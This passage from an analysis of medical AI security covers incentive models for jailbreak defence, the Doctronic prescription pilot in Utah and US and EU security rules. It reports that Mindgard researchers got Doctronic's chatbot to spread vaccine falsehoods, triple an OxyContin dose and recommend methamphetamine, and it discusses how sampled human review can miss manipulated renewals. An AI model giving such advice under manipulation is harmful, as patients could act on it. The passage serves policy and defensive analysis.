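| Security depends on | Vendor spends | Hospital spends | Best for the two together |
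|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | $121,000 | $0 | $135,000 in total |
| The party that does least | $43,000 at most | $43,000 at most | $90,000 each |
| The party that does most | $121,000 | $0 | $135,000 by one party |

When security depends on the two parties' combined spending, the hospital spends nothing, because once the vendor has spent $121,000, another dollar saves the hospital only 20 cents. This free riding does little harm, since total spending is only 10% below the best amount. The loss is much greater when security depends on whichever party spends less. The vendor then gains nothing by spending more than the hospital, so both stop at $43,000, less than half of what would be best.

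### Where jailbreak defence fits

Defending a chatbot doesn't fit neatly into one of Varian's cases, because the developer and the deployer do different jobs. The developer can make an attack less likely to succeed, and only the deployer can decide how much the chatbot is allowed to do. A rough formula for the hospital's expected loss is

*t* × *m* × *f* × *λ*,

where *t* is the chance that someone attacks, *m* is the chance that the attack gets past the model, *f* is the chance that it also gets past the vendor's filter, and *λ* is the damage.

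Suppose *t* is 10%, *m* is 40%, *f* is 50% and *λ* is $10 million, so that the expected loss is $200,000. If the hospital restricts the chatbot's permissions so that an attack can do at most $1 million of damage, it saves $180,000. If the developer first improves the model so that *m* falls to 4%, the same restriction saves only $18,000. If the inconvenience of the restriction costs the hospital $50,000, the hospital should adopt it in the first case but not the second. So a hospital that relies on a good developer may be making a sensible choice.

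The formula is too optimistic if *f* doesn't allow for the prompts that have already fooled the model. A vendor's filter is often another language model, so the same prompt may fool both. Ordinary software can enforce permissions, however. Where removing access would prevent the harm, as with forged prescriptions, the deployer can act alone and should not wait for the developer to solve jailbreaking.

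Limiting a chatbot's permissions is less useful against bad advice, because a chatbot that discusses medicines can give a dangerous answer even if it can do little else. To prevent such answers, the hospital depends mostly on the developer and the vendor. The developer has the advantage that one improvement to the model protects every deployer that uses it.

When an attacker can choose where to attack, security depends most on the party that defends itself least. The older backup model was such a weak point in Anthropic's coding test. A hospital has a similar weakness if ten of its agents are carefully restricted but one can read every record.

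### Interdependent security

Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal studied a related problem in *Interdependent Security* (2003). An airline can check all its own passengers' bags and still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. If the other airline doesn't check its bags, the first has less reason to check its own.

Let *c* be the cost of protection, *L* the loss from an attack, *p* the chance of an attack through a firm's own weakness, and *q* the chance of one through an unprotected partner. Protection is worthwhile when *c* < *pL* if the partner is protected, but only when *c* < *p*(1 − *q*)*L* if the partner is unprotected, because there is a chance *q* that the loss will happen anyway.

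For example, let *p* be 10%, *q* 40%, *L* $1 million and *c* $80,000. If both parties protect themselves, each pays $80,000. If neither does, each has an expected loss of $460,000. But a party that protects itself alone pays $80,000 and still has an expected loss of $400,000 through its partner, for a total of $480,000, so it would rather do nothing. Both could therefore remain unprotected, even though they would be better off if both protected themselves. Each would protect itself if it were sure that the other would, so persuading or compelling one of them may be enough to protect both.

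This applies to an AI agent that reads documents from other organisations. A hospital's agent might receive a referral letter from a clinic whose system had been tampered with. It applies less well to an ordinary jailbreak, since a patient who tricks one hospital's chatbot does not affect the chatbots at other hospitals.

Kunreuther and Heal's result also depends on the loss happening only once, as when a plane is destroyed. A hospital can suffer many prompt injections. If each does its own damage, stopping the ones that come through the hospital's own website is worth just as much whether or not the clinic has defences. The hospital would then have no good reason to wait for the clinic, unless the main damage was to its reputation, which might be ruined only once.

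### Doctronic's prescription pilot in Utah

Doctronic, a startup in New York, runs a telehealth clinic and a free public chatbot that answers health questions. In October 2025 it agreed with Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's licensing division to test an AI system that renews prescriptions. The state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026 and described it as the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

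Utah published the signed contract as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). It contains many safeguards:

- Patients prove their identity and photograph an old prescription or pill bottle. The system then checks the details against Surescripts, a service that holds prescription records.
- The AI can renew only existing prescriptions, for 30, 60 or 90 days, and only for drugs on an approved list of about 190. It cannot change a dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid.
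- A case that is complex or contains conflicting information goes to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for one.
- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews each one afterwards. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

On 23 January, Mindgard, a London company that sells AI security tools, warned Doctronic's support team that its researchers could manipulate Doctronic's chatbot. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, Mindgard received an automated message two days later that the issue was resolved. On 27 January, Mindgard wrote again that the flaws were still there and that it planned to publish. Two days later, the support system again showed the ticket as closed.

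Mindgard reported in March that its researchers had got the chatbot to spread false claims about vaccines, triple a dose of the opioid OxyContin and recommend methamphetamine as a treatment. Aaron Portnoy, Mindgard's chief product officer, told Axios that such systems were "some of the easiest things that I've broken in my entire career".

The researchers tested the public chatbot, which is not the system in the Utah pilot. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, accepted that people can prompt a chatbot to produce unsafe text, but said, "that text doesn't authorize a prescription" (MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*). He said the Utah system reads the patient's drugs from their records, checks doses against outside databases and cannot alter a prescription, whatever text the chatbot produces. The state's AI office replied that it knew about such risks before the pilot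 began and designed the safeguards with them in mind. It also called independent red-teaming valuable.

Doctronic's reply is convincing about OxyContin. The drug is a controlled substance, so it isn't on the approved list, and the chatbot cannot supply it even if it recommends a triple dose. This is a good example of limiting a system's permissions instead of relying on the model's behaviour. Pavelle added that he did not know of "a large black market for statins", which is a fair argument that few people would want to attack the system to get the drugs that are on the list.

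The reply is less reassuring about the public chatbot, which the company says serves tens of thousands of people a day. If a user manipulates the chatbot, the false advice will usually appear only in that user's conversation, but Mindgard warned that the user could also distort a medical summary that a doctor might later rely on. Doctronic says that a licensed physician reviews every prescription nationwide before authorising it, so the risk depends largely on how carefully physicians read those summaries.

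Outsiders also had no way to check what Pavelle said about the Utah system. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told MedCity News that his company could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed. A patient deciding whether to use the pilot would have had to choose which company to believe, and both had a financial interest, since Mindgard profits from concern about AI security and Doctronic from confidence in its product.

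### What happened after the report

After about three months, the state's AI office posted an update on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and physicians were still approving every renewal. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to "typical users" much less likely. This is a fair test of everyday safety, but a poor test of how well the system withstands attackers, who don't behave like typical users.

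On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling on the state to "immediately suspend" the pilot, which they said it had authorised without consulting or notifying them (Axios, *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions*, 2026). The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the system before launch and that a physician was still checking every renewal.

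The clinicians who reviewed the drug list missed at least one risk. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the AI office proposed in May to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and to add screening questions for blood thinners. It later removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in headache medicines. These were ordinary medical risks unrelated to jailbreaks, but the oversight shows that even an expert buyer can miss a weakness until someone else examines the product.

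Utah also tightened its supervision. In March, a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum* complained that the state planned no independent evaluation, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The state's later slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, list an independent evaluation as under way. They also report that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that the system tended to be too cautious. Under revised rules, described in the AI office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, physicians must approve in advance the first 250 renewals for each group of drugs, not just the first 250 overall as before.

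Opposition continued on 25 June, when the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the medical board to express concern and ask for strong safeguards. But the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026). By October, two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had joined the state's experiment, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). Doctronic's original term was due to end that month, and continuing the pilot required a new decision by the AI office.

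By then, Utah had approved a system that can start a new treatment. Nolla Health's app prescribes acne creams, chosen only from approved treatments, and cannot prescribe pills (ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026)). Physicians will approve every prescription for the first 100 patients and review those for the next 500 after they are issued. This again limits the damage a manipulated model could do.

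### How much the pilot tested resistance to attack

Utah was not Doctronic's customer, but like a large buyer, it had the power to demand tests. The tests in the original agreement measure how often the AI approves renewals, how often physicians agree with it and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy. They also measure how often people ask for a human and how satisfied patients are, but not what happens when someone tries to manipulate the system.

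In any case, the results would be weak evidence of how well the system resists attacks. If physicians found no dangerous errors among 250 ordinary renewals, the state could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1.2%. But if none of those 250 patients tried to trick the system, the results would be the same whether the system could resist every attack or none.

Later checks could miss attacks too. If physicians review a random 10% of renewals, it takes seven manipulated renewals to give them a better than even chance of reviewing at least one. If they review 5%, it takes 14. The reviewer also has to notice that something is wrong. Doctronic has other defences, including a second AI that monitors conversations as they happen, and it says it regularly tests its own systems with attacks.

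Utah's newer requirements are closer to what a careful buyer would ask for. The AI office says outside evaluators will examine new proposals for technical as well as clinical problems. For systems that start new treatments, independent auditors also "stress-test system guardrails", and companies must report a critical failure within 24 hours. So a powerful buyer can get this kind of testing, but Utah's first agreement did not include it.

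### Heidi in New Zealand

Heidi is an AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. In New Zealand it was classed as an administrative tool. That label is reasonable if judged only by a scribe's purpose, since Heidi cannot prescribe and the doctor is supposed to correct the draft. Judged by permissions alone, Heidi is safer than Doctronic's system.

But other people act on medical notes. If an AI scribe were manipulated into recording the wrong dose and a busy doctor approved the note, the next doctor might prescribe that dose without knowing that software had written it. Doctronic's system has to check a prescription against outside records before renewing it, but a free-text note has no equivalent list of permitted contents, so the doctor's reading may be the only check.

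The label also affects what buyers ask. A hospital that thinks it is buying office software may compare prices and privacy terms but never ask whether anyone has red-teamed the product. For security purposes, it would be more useful to classify products by the worst that could happen if an attacker controlled their output.

### Duties and losses in the contracts

Contracts could correct some of these problems by making the party that controls a risk pay for the resulting losses, but developers and vendors usually write terms that shift those losses to the users of their products.

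Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 left business customers to decide whether the model's output suited their purpose and whether a person should review it. The company's usage policy that year required a qualified professional to review medical advice before it reached a consumer. With some exceptions, the terms limited liability to the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's business terms had a similar 12-month limit.

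It makes sense for deployers to have some of these duties. Anthropic cannot know whether a hospital's chatbot answers questions about parking or chemotherapy, and only the hospital can assign a nurse to check the answers. But Anthropic also cannot easily see whether the nurse reads them, so developers have trouble telling careless deployers from careful ones until something goes wrong.

A liability limit based on fees can leave a vendor with little at stake. Suppose a hospital pays a vendor $50,000 a year under a contract with the same 12-month limit, and a jailbreak costs the hospital $10 million. The hospital can recover at most $50,000, or 0.5% of its loss. If the chance of an attack is 10%, the vendor's potential loss from this customer is $5,000. In the worked example, security spending was worthwhile only above a potential loss of $100,000, so a vendor that cared only about paying compensation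 would need more than 20 such customers before it spent anything. In practice, the vendor would also worry about losing business, which may be the stronger incentive.

Doctronic's terms with its users went further. The AI office reviewed them in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May and found a statement that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The chatbot was free and a video visit with a doctor cost $39, so the limit would have exceeded $200 only for a patient who paid for at least six visits in six months.

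Utah had protected itself better. In the October 2025 agreement, Doctronic took full responsibility for monitoring and running the system and promised to cover any claims against the two state agencies. The agreement preserved patients' right to sue but didn't stop the company from asking them to accept terms limiting what they could recover. In May, the AI office proposed to delete the malpractice clause and lift the $200 limit for prescription renewals. It now bars companies in its programme from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires them to have insurance or set aside their own funds.

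The agreement is much vaguer about attacks. Its cybersecurity clause requires "reasonable protections against data leaks", separate systems for testing, enough server capacity and checks that nobody has altered the software. These are useful, but a jailbreak can succeed without leaking data or altering any software. Doctronic also has to keep its security up to date with "emerging threats", which might cover jailbreaks. It has to report complaints and any harm to patients, but the agreement does not specifically require it to report attempted attacks or warnings from researchers, such as the two that Mindgard sent in January.

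Responsibility is also unclear for the physicians whose names appear on the renewals. The AI office says they are accountable for each one and that their licensing standards are "untouched". Yet in the original agreement, the licensing division promised not to enforce several professional conduct rules against a physician merely for being the named prescriber, if he relied on the AI and did not deal with the patient directly. Patients could still sue him, but his licence would be at less risk than if he had approved the renewal himself, so he has less reason to find out how easily someone could fool the system.

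## Security rules for medical devices, hospitals and AI systems

Only 2.13% of the medical devices containing software that reached the American market between 2002 and 2016 had a public product summary that mentioned cybersecurity. Stern, Gordon and colleagues (2019), in *Cybersecurity features of digital medical devices*, took this figure from summaries published by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a device can go on sale. The share rose from an average of 1.4% in the first decade to 5.5% in 2015 and 2016. It ranged from zero to 22.2% across device types.

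A summary cannot show whether a device is secure. A company may leave out a good defence because nobody asked about it, or because describing it would help attackers. It may also mention a password without adding that every unit has the same one. Some devices contain software but never connect to anything, so there is little to describe. The figure is better evidence of information asymmetry than of insecure devices, because a hospital that read the summaries before buying would have learned almost nothing about security.

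Before 2023, the FDA's cybersecurity advice for medical devices was voluntary. Since then, makers of new devices have faced a mandate, a legal requirement to have certain security measures, backed by a penalty or by refusal of market access. Comparing the two periods is one of the few ways to see what a mandate adds.

### How voluntary the early guidance was

The FDA issued guidance in 2014 on the security information companies should submit before selling a device, and in 2016 on handling vulnerabilities after sale. The rise to 5.5% came just after the 2014 guidance, which may have had some effect. But more devices were also connecting to networks, which would have given companies more to describe even without the guidance.

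In practice the guidance was only partly voluntary, because a company still had to convince the FDA that its device was safe. *FDA should further integrate its review of cybersecurity*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department, found that reviewers often asked for more information when an application contained too little about security. They almost always cleared networked devices in the end, because the companies sent documents that satisfied them.

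The companies may have already done the security work without writing it up, done it once the FDA asked, or learned what to write. The high clearance rate fits all three explanations. *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* (Jung and Son, 2026) compares the rules in Korea, the United States and the EU, and concludes that device makers in all three have to follow the official guidance in practice, although it is formally non-binding. The 2023 mandate replaced such guidance, so its effect should be smaller than if companies had previously been free to ignore security.

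### What Section 524B requires

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which became law in December 2022, sets mandatory cybersecurity requirements for "cyber devices". A cyber device contains or consists of software, can connect to the internet, and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets the ability to connect to the internet very broadly. Under its current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), a USB port is enough, even if engineers use it only briefly during servicing.

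Before selling a new cyber device, the maker must submit or show that it has:

- A plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale. This includes procedures for coordinated disclosure, in which outside researchers report a flaw and the company tells users about it. If Doctronic's public chatbot had been a cyber device, the company would have needed a procedure for warnings like Mindgard's, which its support system closed twice.
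- Secure development and patching. The company needs processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and the systems connected to it are secure. It must offer patches for known, unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular schedule, and for critical ones as soon as possible. The FDA accepts that the schedule can depend on the risk, which is usually lower for a connected thermometer than for a surgical robot.
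- A software bill of materials, which is a list of the device's software components, including free and off-the-shelf ones. In December 2021, for example, researchers found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a vast range of products. A hospital with such lists could have searched them for Log4j instead of asking the maker of every device.

A similar list for chatbots could tell a hospital which model its vendor uses, and whether it is still the small one from 2024.

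The requirements apply to applications submitted from 29 March 2023, according to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. The FDA (2023) said that until 1 October it would generally not refuse an application only because cybersecurity information was missing, and would work with the company to complete it. Since then it has been able to refuse incomplete applications. Devices similar to one already on sale take a quicker route to market, but the FDA puts the electronic application on hold if the cybersecurity section lacks the right attachments.

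The threat of being refused market access can be a much stronger incentive than a fine. As an invented example, suppose a new infusion pump would earn its maker $1 million a month, and proper security work costs $300,000 but wins no extra customers. The maker would do better to skip the work if nothing required it, but if the FDA keeps the pump off the market until the work is done, a nine-day delay would cost as much as the work. The mandate also stops a competitor from skipping the work and using the $300,000 it saves to undercut the maker, provided that the FDA can tell careful work from careless work.

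A device maker's duties continue after the sale. *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025), a note for device companies by the law firm Morgan Lewis, points out that failing to maintain the security processes is now itself a prohibited act.

The FDA reissued its guidance on 3 February 2026 without tightening the rules. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes the revisions as minor changes and technical clarifications. Their main purpose was to match new quality-management rules, based on an international standard, that had taken effect the day before. Much of the detail remains a recommendation, and a company may propose another way of meeting the law. For example, the FDA asks for penetration tests, in which people try to break into the device, and asks how long the tests lasted and how independent the testers were.

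### Better paperwork or better security

FDA reviewers seem to read the applications closely. Blue Goat Cyber's *Top FDA Cybersecurity Deficiencies* (2026) draws on more than 30 letters in which the FDA asked companies for further information. In one letter, the FDA complained nine times that the company had given only a high-level description. Reviewers also refused to accept vulnerability scanning, an automated search for known flaws, as a substitute for penetration testing.

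This matters because some paperwork is hard to produce without doing the work. A company can write a security policy quickly, but it has to run a penetration test before it can honestly submit the results. However, Blue Goat Cyber sells help with these applications. Such letters also go only to companies that have fallen short somewhere, so they do not show how common the faults are or whether they are becoming rarer.

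Ostermann, Mathias and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity requirements for medical devices in the EU and US*, checked whether the American guidance and its European counterpart covered the causes of ten important vulnerabilities found in medical devices. The American guidance covered all ten, but the European guidance did not explicitly cover three, all of which came from login details built permanently into the software. The team also checked both against a list of the ten most common types of weakness, of which the American guidance covered three only by implication and the European guidance five.

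This shows that the FDA is mostly asking for the right things, at least with hindsight, but not that companies do them well. Ostermann and colleagues write that the effect of these documents on security "has yet to be evaluated", and mention critics who think such guidance raises costs without improving anything.

At first sight, the FDA's public warnings suggest that the mandate had a large effect. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026) lists 18 alerts about vulnerabilities between June 2013 and January 2025. Seventeen came before the mandate started in March 2023 and only one after it, a drop that may not be due to chance. At the average rate before the mandate, one would expect about three alerts in the 22 months after it started, and the chance of seeing one or none would be about 17%. At the higher rate of 2018 to 2022, one would expect nearly five, and the chance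 falls to about 5%.

The mandate is an unlikely explanation, though, because most of these alerts concerned devices that hospitals and patients had been using for some time, which it does not cover. The single later alert concerned a Chinese-made patient monitor sold in the United States since 2011. The FDA may also have changed its view of which flaws deserve a public warning.

Counting injuries or ransomware attacks on hospitals would not help either. The FDA knew of no injuries from any of the 18 sets of vulnerabilities. GAO's *Medical Device Cybersecurity* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors, cites the health department's view that flaws in medical devices are not among the most common ways into a hospital's network. Even perfectly secure devices might therefore leave the number of ransomware attacks almost unchanged. Official records of device faults are also too coarse to be much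 use. Jung and Son note that these records rely on categories like "computer software problem", which could mean an attack or a frozen screen.

A fairer test would compare similar devices whose makers applied shortly before and shortly after 29 March 2023, when the mandate took effect. The same independent testers would attack all of them. If the later devices were no harder to break into, the mandate would have produced mostly paperwork. Some companies may have prepared early or hurried to apply before the deadline, so the comparison would be imperfect, but it would measure security directly.

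### Devices already in hospitals

A hospital bed has 10 to 15 connected devices on average, and their hardware can last 10 to 30 years, according to the opening statement in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's hearing record, *Aging Technology, Emerging Threats* (2025). The software becomes obsolete much sooner. Section 524B does not apply to devices that the FDA authorised before it took effect, unless the maker changes a device enough to need a new application.

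This makes the mandate slow to work. If hospitals replace equipment at a steady rate and devices last 20 years, they will have replaced about 18% of them between March 2023 and December 2026. The share would be about 37% if devices last 10 years and 12% if they last 30. These figures overstate how many devices the mandate covers, because a hospital can still buy a new unit of a model that the FDA cleared in 2021.

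Many of the older devices have serious problems. GAO quotes an FBI notice that 53% of connected medical devices and other internet-linked equipment in hospitals had known critical vulnerabilities in January 2022. The figure came from a security firm and does not separate medical devices from other equipment such as door locks, but it is a useful baseline from before the mandate. Nobody knows how many devices are too old to protect. Members of Congress asked the witnesses at the 2025 hearing for a number but did not get one (Morgan Lewis, *Key Messaging from Aging Technology, Emerging Threats*, 2025). An FDA-commissioned study by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, had also concluded that more data was needed on the risks from such devices (RAPS, *Legacy devices report highlights need for data to support future policies*).

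The exemption may give manufacturers a reason to leave old products unchanged. If a company wants to improve an old scanner and the change needs the FDA's permission, it has to meet Section 524B. Morgan Lewis warns that companies with outdated hardware may have to redesign it substantially, and that neither the law nor the guidance makes an exception for them. Some companies will do this, but others may keep selling the old version. The FDA reduces the problem by asking for less information about changes that are unlikely to affect security.

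Patches protect a device only if the hospital installs them. The law requires makers to offer patches, but the FDA does not regulate how health systems use their devices (Healthcare IT News' *It's time FDA and CISA update their medical device agreement, says GAO*). A hospital can leave a patch uninstalled for a year without breaking the FDA's rules. In Varian's terms, the device's security depends on whichever does less, the maker or the hospital.

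The FDA also needs enough experts to examine the applications. At the hearing, Representative Yvette Clarke argued that the standards would become irrelevant without them. The administration was planning to cut 3,500 of the agency's staff. The health department had said device reviewers would keep their jobs, but Clarke pointed out that other staff support their work.

### False Claims Act cases

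Companies that sell to the US government also risk liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a company that obtained federal money by making false statements. Whistleblowers can bring a case on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds.

In July 2025, Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle a whistleblower case. According to Morgan Lewis, the whistleblower alleged that Illumina ignored vulnerabilities in its products and so misled the federal agencies that paid for them. The FDA had issued a public alert about some of the company's sequencers in June 2022. The settlement does not prove the allegations.

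The complaint and the settlement both relied on older quality rules, although the case is sometimes treated as a result of the new mandate. It is therefore evidence that the government could already punish poor device security in some circumstances. Section 524B should make similar cases easier, because companies now have to tell the FDA specifically how they handle vulnerabilities, and specific statements are easier to prove false.

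Whistleblowers help with the problem of lemons because a vendor's engineers often know about ignored flaws that a hospital cannot see. The False Claims Act gives those engineers a financial reason to report them, and the Illumina whistleblower received $1.9 million. However, the law punishes false statements rather than bad security. A vendor that promises nothing about jailbreaks has made no false statement about them, so a company with a weak product might respond by promising less.

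### The proposed update to the HIPAA Security Rule

Hospitals come under different rules. The Security Rule of HIPAA, the main American law on health privacy, requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to protect electronic patient data. But many of its measures, including encryption, are "addressable", which means a hospital can use an alternative, or do without, if it documents why the measure would be unreasonable.

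In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing most of this discretion. With few exceptions, hospitals would have to encrypt patient data and use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. They would have to keep an inventory of their technology, scan for vulnerabilities every six months and commission a penetration test every year. They would also need written procedures for restoring critical systems within 72 hours. Unlike Section 524B, the proposal would apply to systems hospitals already have.

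The department estimated that the update would cost everyone covered by the rule a combined $9 billion or so in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four, or $33 billion in total. It calculated that the update would pay for itself if it reduced the number of people affected by data breaches by 7% to 16%. This break-even target seems modest, but it is not a forecast of what the measures would achieve. The calculation is based on exposed records, so any lives saved by preventing ransomware would be an additional benefit.

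Healthcare providers objected strongly to the proposal. In February 2025 a group of associations, including the College of Healthcare Information Management Executives, asked the new administration to withdraw it. They argued that it would be a huge financial burden, especially for small and rural hospitals, and that its deadlines were unrealistic. They also said it conflicted with a 2021 law that requires regulators to consider the security practices an organisation already follows.

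The complaint about cost is plausible because many hospitals barely make a profit. But if most of the benefit goes to patients and neighbouring hospitals, the cost is a better reason to subsidise the security measures than to drop them.

The government has moved its target date for the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027. The proposal would give hospitals 240 days after publication to comply, so even if the government meets the new date and keeps the 240-day period, most of the requirements would not be binding until about March 2028. The government could also weaken or abandon the rule.

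The device mandate was probably easier to pass because it exempted existing products. Makers could plan for it when designing their next device, and many had already been answering the FDA's questions for years. The HIPAA update would have imposed costs on every hospital at the same time. If this explanation is right, the mandates that governments can adopt most easily are also the slowest to improve security.

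### New York's hospital regulation

New York State did adopt a mandate for existing hospitals. Its regulation took effect on 2 October 2024 and immediately required general hospitals to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the state within 72 hours. They had another year to meet the other requirements, which include:

- a chief information security officer, who may work for an outside firm
- a risk assessment and a penetration test every year
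- multi-factor authentication for people who connect from outside, unless the security officer approves an equivalent
- a written plan for responding to incidents

The federal government proposed much of this three months later. The state had also made up to $500 million available for healthcare technology upgrades, including cybersecurity, which must have reduced the hospitals' opposition. So a government can impose such rules on hospitals with thin margins, at least if it offers them time and money. The regulation covers only general hospitals, though, not independent clinics or nursing homes.

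It will be hard to tell for some time whether the New York regulation has made hospitals safer. The state has roughly 200 general hospitals. At the national rate for 2016 to 2021, about one of them would suffer a ransomware attack each year, so a year without any would be very weak evidence that the regulation works. If the true rate is now seven times as high and the regulation halves it, attacks would fall from about nine a year to about four. Ruling out chance would still take around three years of data from before the change and three from after. The duty to report incidents may also make attacks look more common, because the state hears about more of them.

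The annual penetration test could include a hospital's chatbot. But the regulation has no specific requirement about attacks on AI, and a tester hired to examine the hospital's network may not test the chatbot at all.

### What American regulators ask about attacks on AI

The FDA has gone furthest, with draft guidance in January 2025 recommending that makers of devices containing AI include attacks on the AI in their threat modelling. Threat modelling means working out in advance who might attack a device, how they would do it and what would stop them. The FDA's examples of attacks include tampering with training data, stealing the model and evasion. Jailbreaks and prompt injections most resemble evasion, because the attacker manipulates the input.

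This guidance was still a draft in March 2026, when Jung and Son collected their documents. Korea had already published guidelines for licensing large language models as medical devices, ahead of the United States and the EU.

Even without the draft, the FDA can use Section 524B to ask about jailbreaks. A medical chatbot that the FDA regulates as a device and that connects to the internet is a cyber device, so its maker must give reasonable assurance that it is secure. The general guidance already recommends testing for "abuse or misuse cases, malformed and unexpected inputs". A reviewer could reasonably take that to include red-teaming the chatbot, but probably not every reviewer does. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) find in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* that regulators rarely require tests of adversarial robustness for medical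 AI.

Two other parts of the FDA's guidance would transfer well to chatbots:

- The FDA explains that a company may reasonably leave an ordinary software defect unfixed if it is rare and does little harm, but that a defect an attacker can exploit may need fixing anyway. The same is true of a chatbot's rare mistakes.
- The FDA wants makers to consider attacks that harm many patients at once, such as one that restarts every bedside monitor on a network when there are too few nurses to watch all the patients. One jailbreak used against many hospitals would be a similar case.

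Jung and Son found that in all three jurisdictions, the duty to report a problem with a device depends largely on whether a patient came to harm, or could have. Companies often handle vulnerabilities and near misses through separate security procedures. If someone jailbreaks a medical chatbot and a pharmacist catches the false advice in time, the regulator may never hear about it. If such cases go unreported, regulators would have little data on how often people attack these systems.

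HIPAA and its proposed update treat AI mainly as a possible source of patient data leaks. In explaining the proposal, the health department said that hospitals should include AI tools that handle patient data in their inventories and risk assessments. A hospital that did this would know which chatbots it had, but a chatbot can recommend a dangerous drug without revealing patient data.

### Articles 15 and 26 of the EU AI Act

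Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires "high-risk" AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour or outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the defences must cover tampering with training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. That wording is broad enough to include most jailbreaks and prompt injections.

The duty falls on the "provider", which in the Act means the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. For a hospital's chatbot, this would usually be the vendor. A hospital can become the provider itself, for example if it starts using a general-purpose chatbot to decide which emergency patients to treat first.

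Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems, such as hospitals, to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. A hospital that thinks its system has become dangerous must stop using it and tell the provider. It must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. These duties overlap with the human review and logging that a careful hospital would choose anyway. But Article 26 does not require the hospital to red-team the system or limit its permissions, unless the provider's instructions include these steps.

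This division suits flaws in the vendor's own product better than weaknesses that the hospital creates. For example, if a hospital connects a thoroughly tested chatbot to an unprotected email inbox, the vendor's tests will not have covered injections that arrive by email. The vendor could forbid such connections in its instructions, so a lot depends on how well it writes them.

The most important limit on Article 15 is that it applies only to "high-risk" AI. The Act defines this as AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment, which include many medical devices, and AI for a list of sensitive uses such as emergency triage, credit scoring and pricing life or health insurance. A chatbot that gives out visiting hours is in neither group, so Article 15 does not apply to it, though its provider must still make clear to patients that they are talking to a machine.

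Article 15 of the Act was originally due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026 and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. On either timetable, Article 15 does not yet bind makers of medical devices in December 2026, so the Act's effect on their security can still only be predicted, although some companies will have started preparing.

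Developers have had duties for longer. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to carry out and document adversarial testing, including red-teaming. This helps every hospital whose vendor uses such a model, but the requirement does not cover the vendor's own filters and instructions, or the small, cheap models that Lee and colleagues found easy to manipulate.

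### Deployers that no rule reaches

The table shows how these rules apply to some typical uses of AI. It leaves out general laws on consumer protection and negligence.

| Use of AI | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Software that reads scans | Section 524B, if the maker applied after March 2023 | Articles 15 and 26, from August 2027 at the earliest |
| Chatbot that books a hospital's appointments | HIPAA, for patient data only | Data protection law, and a duty to disclose that it is a machine |
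| Scribe that drafts a doctor's notes | HIPAA, for patient data only, unless it counts as a device | Data protection law, unless it counts as a device |
| Software that prices health insurance | HIPAA, for patient data only | Articles 15 and 26 |
| Shop's customer-service chatbot | Nothing specific to attacks on AI | Data protection law, and a duty to disclose that it is a machine |

In the United States, none of these rules specifically requires a deployer to defend its AI against jailbreaks. Section 524B binds the companies that make devices, and HIPAA and New York's regulation cover hospitals' computer systems and data in general. A hospital could comply with all three without ever testing its chatbot. Utah came closer by writing safeguards into its agreement with Doctronic, but these safeguards bind only companies that join the state's programme.

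The largest gap in the health care rules is for administrative tools. Regulators usually decide whether software is a medical device by its intended purpose, so an AI scribe such as Heidi can fall outside the device rules even though doctors later rely on its notes. A general-purpose chatbot that a doctor consults on her own phone can also fall outside them, because its developer does not sell it as a medical device. The hospital may not know that she uses it.

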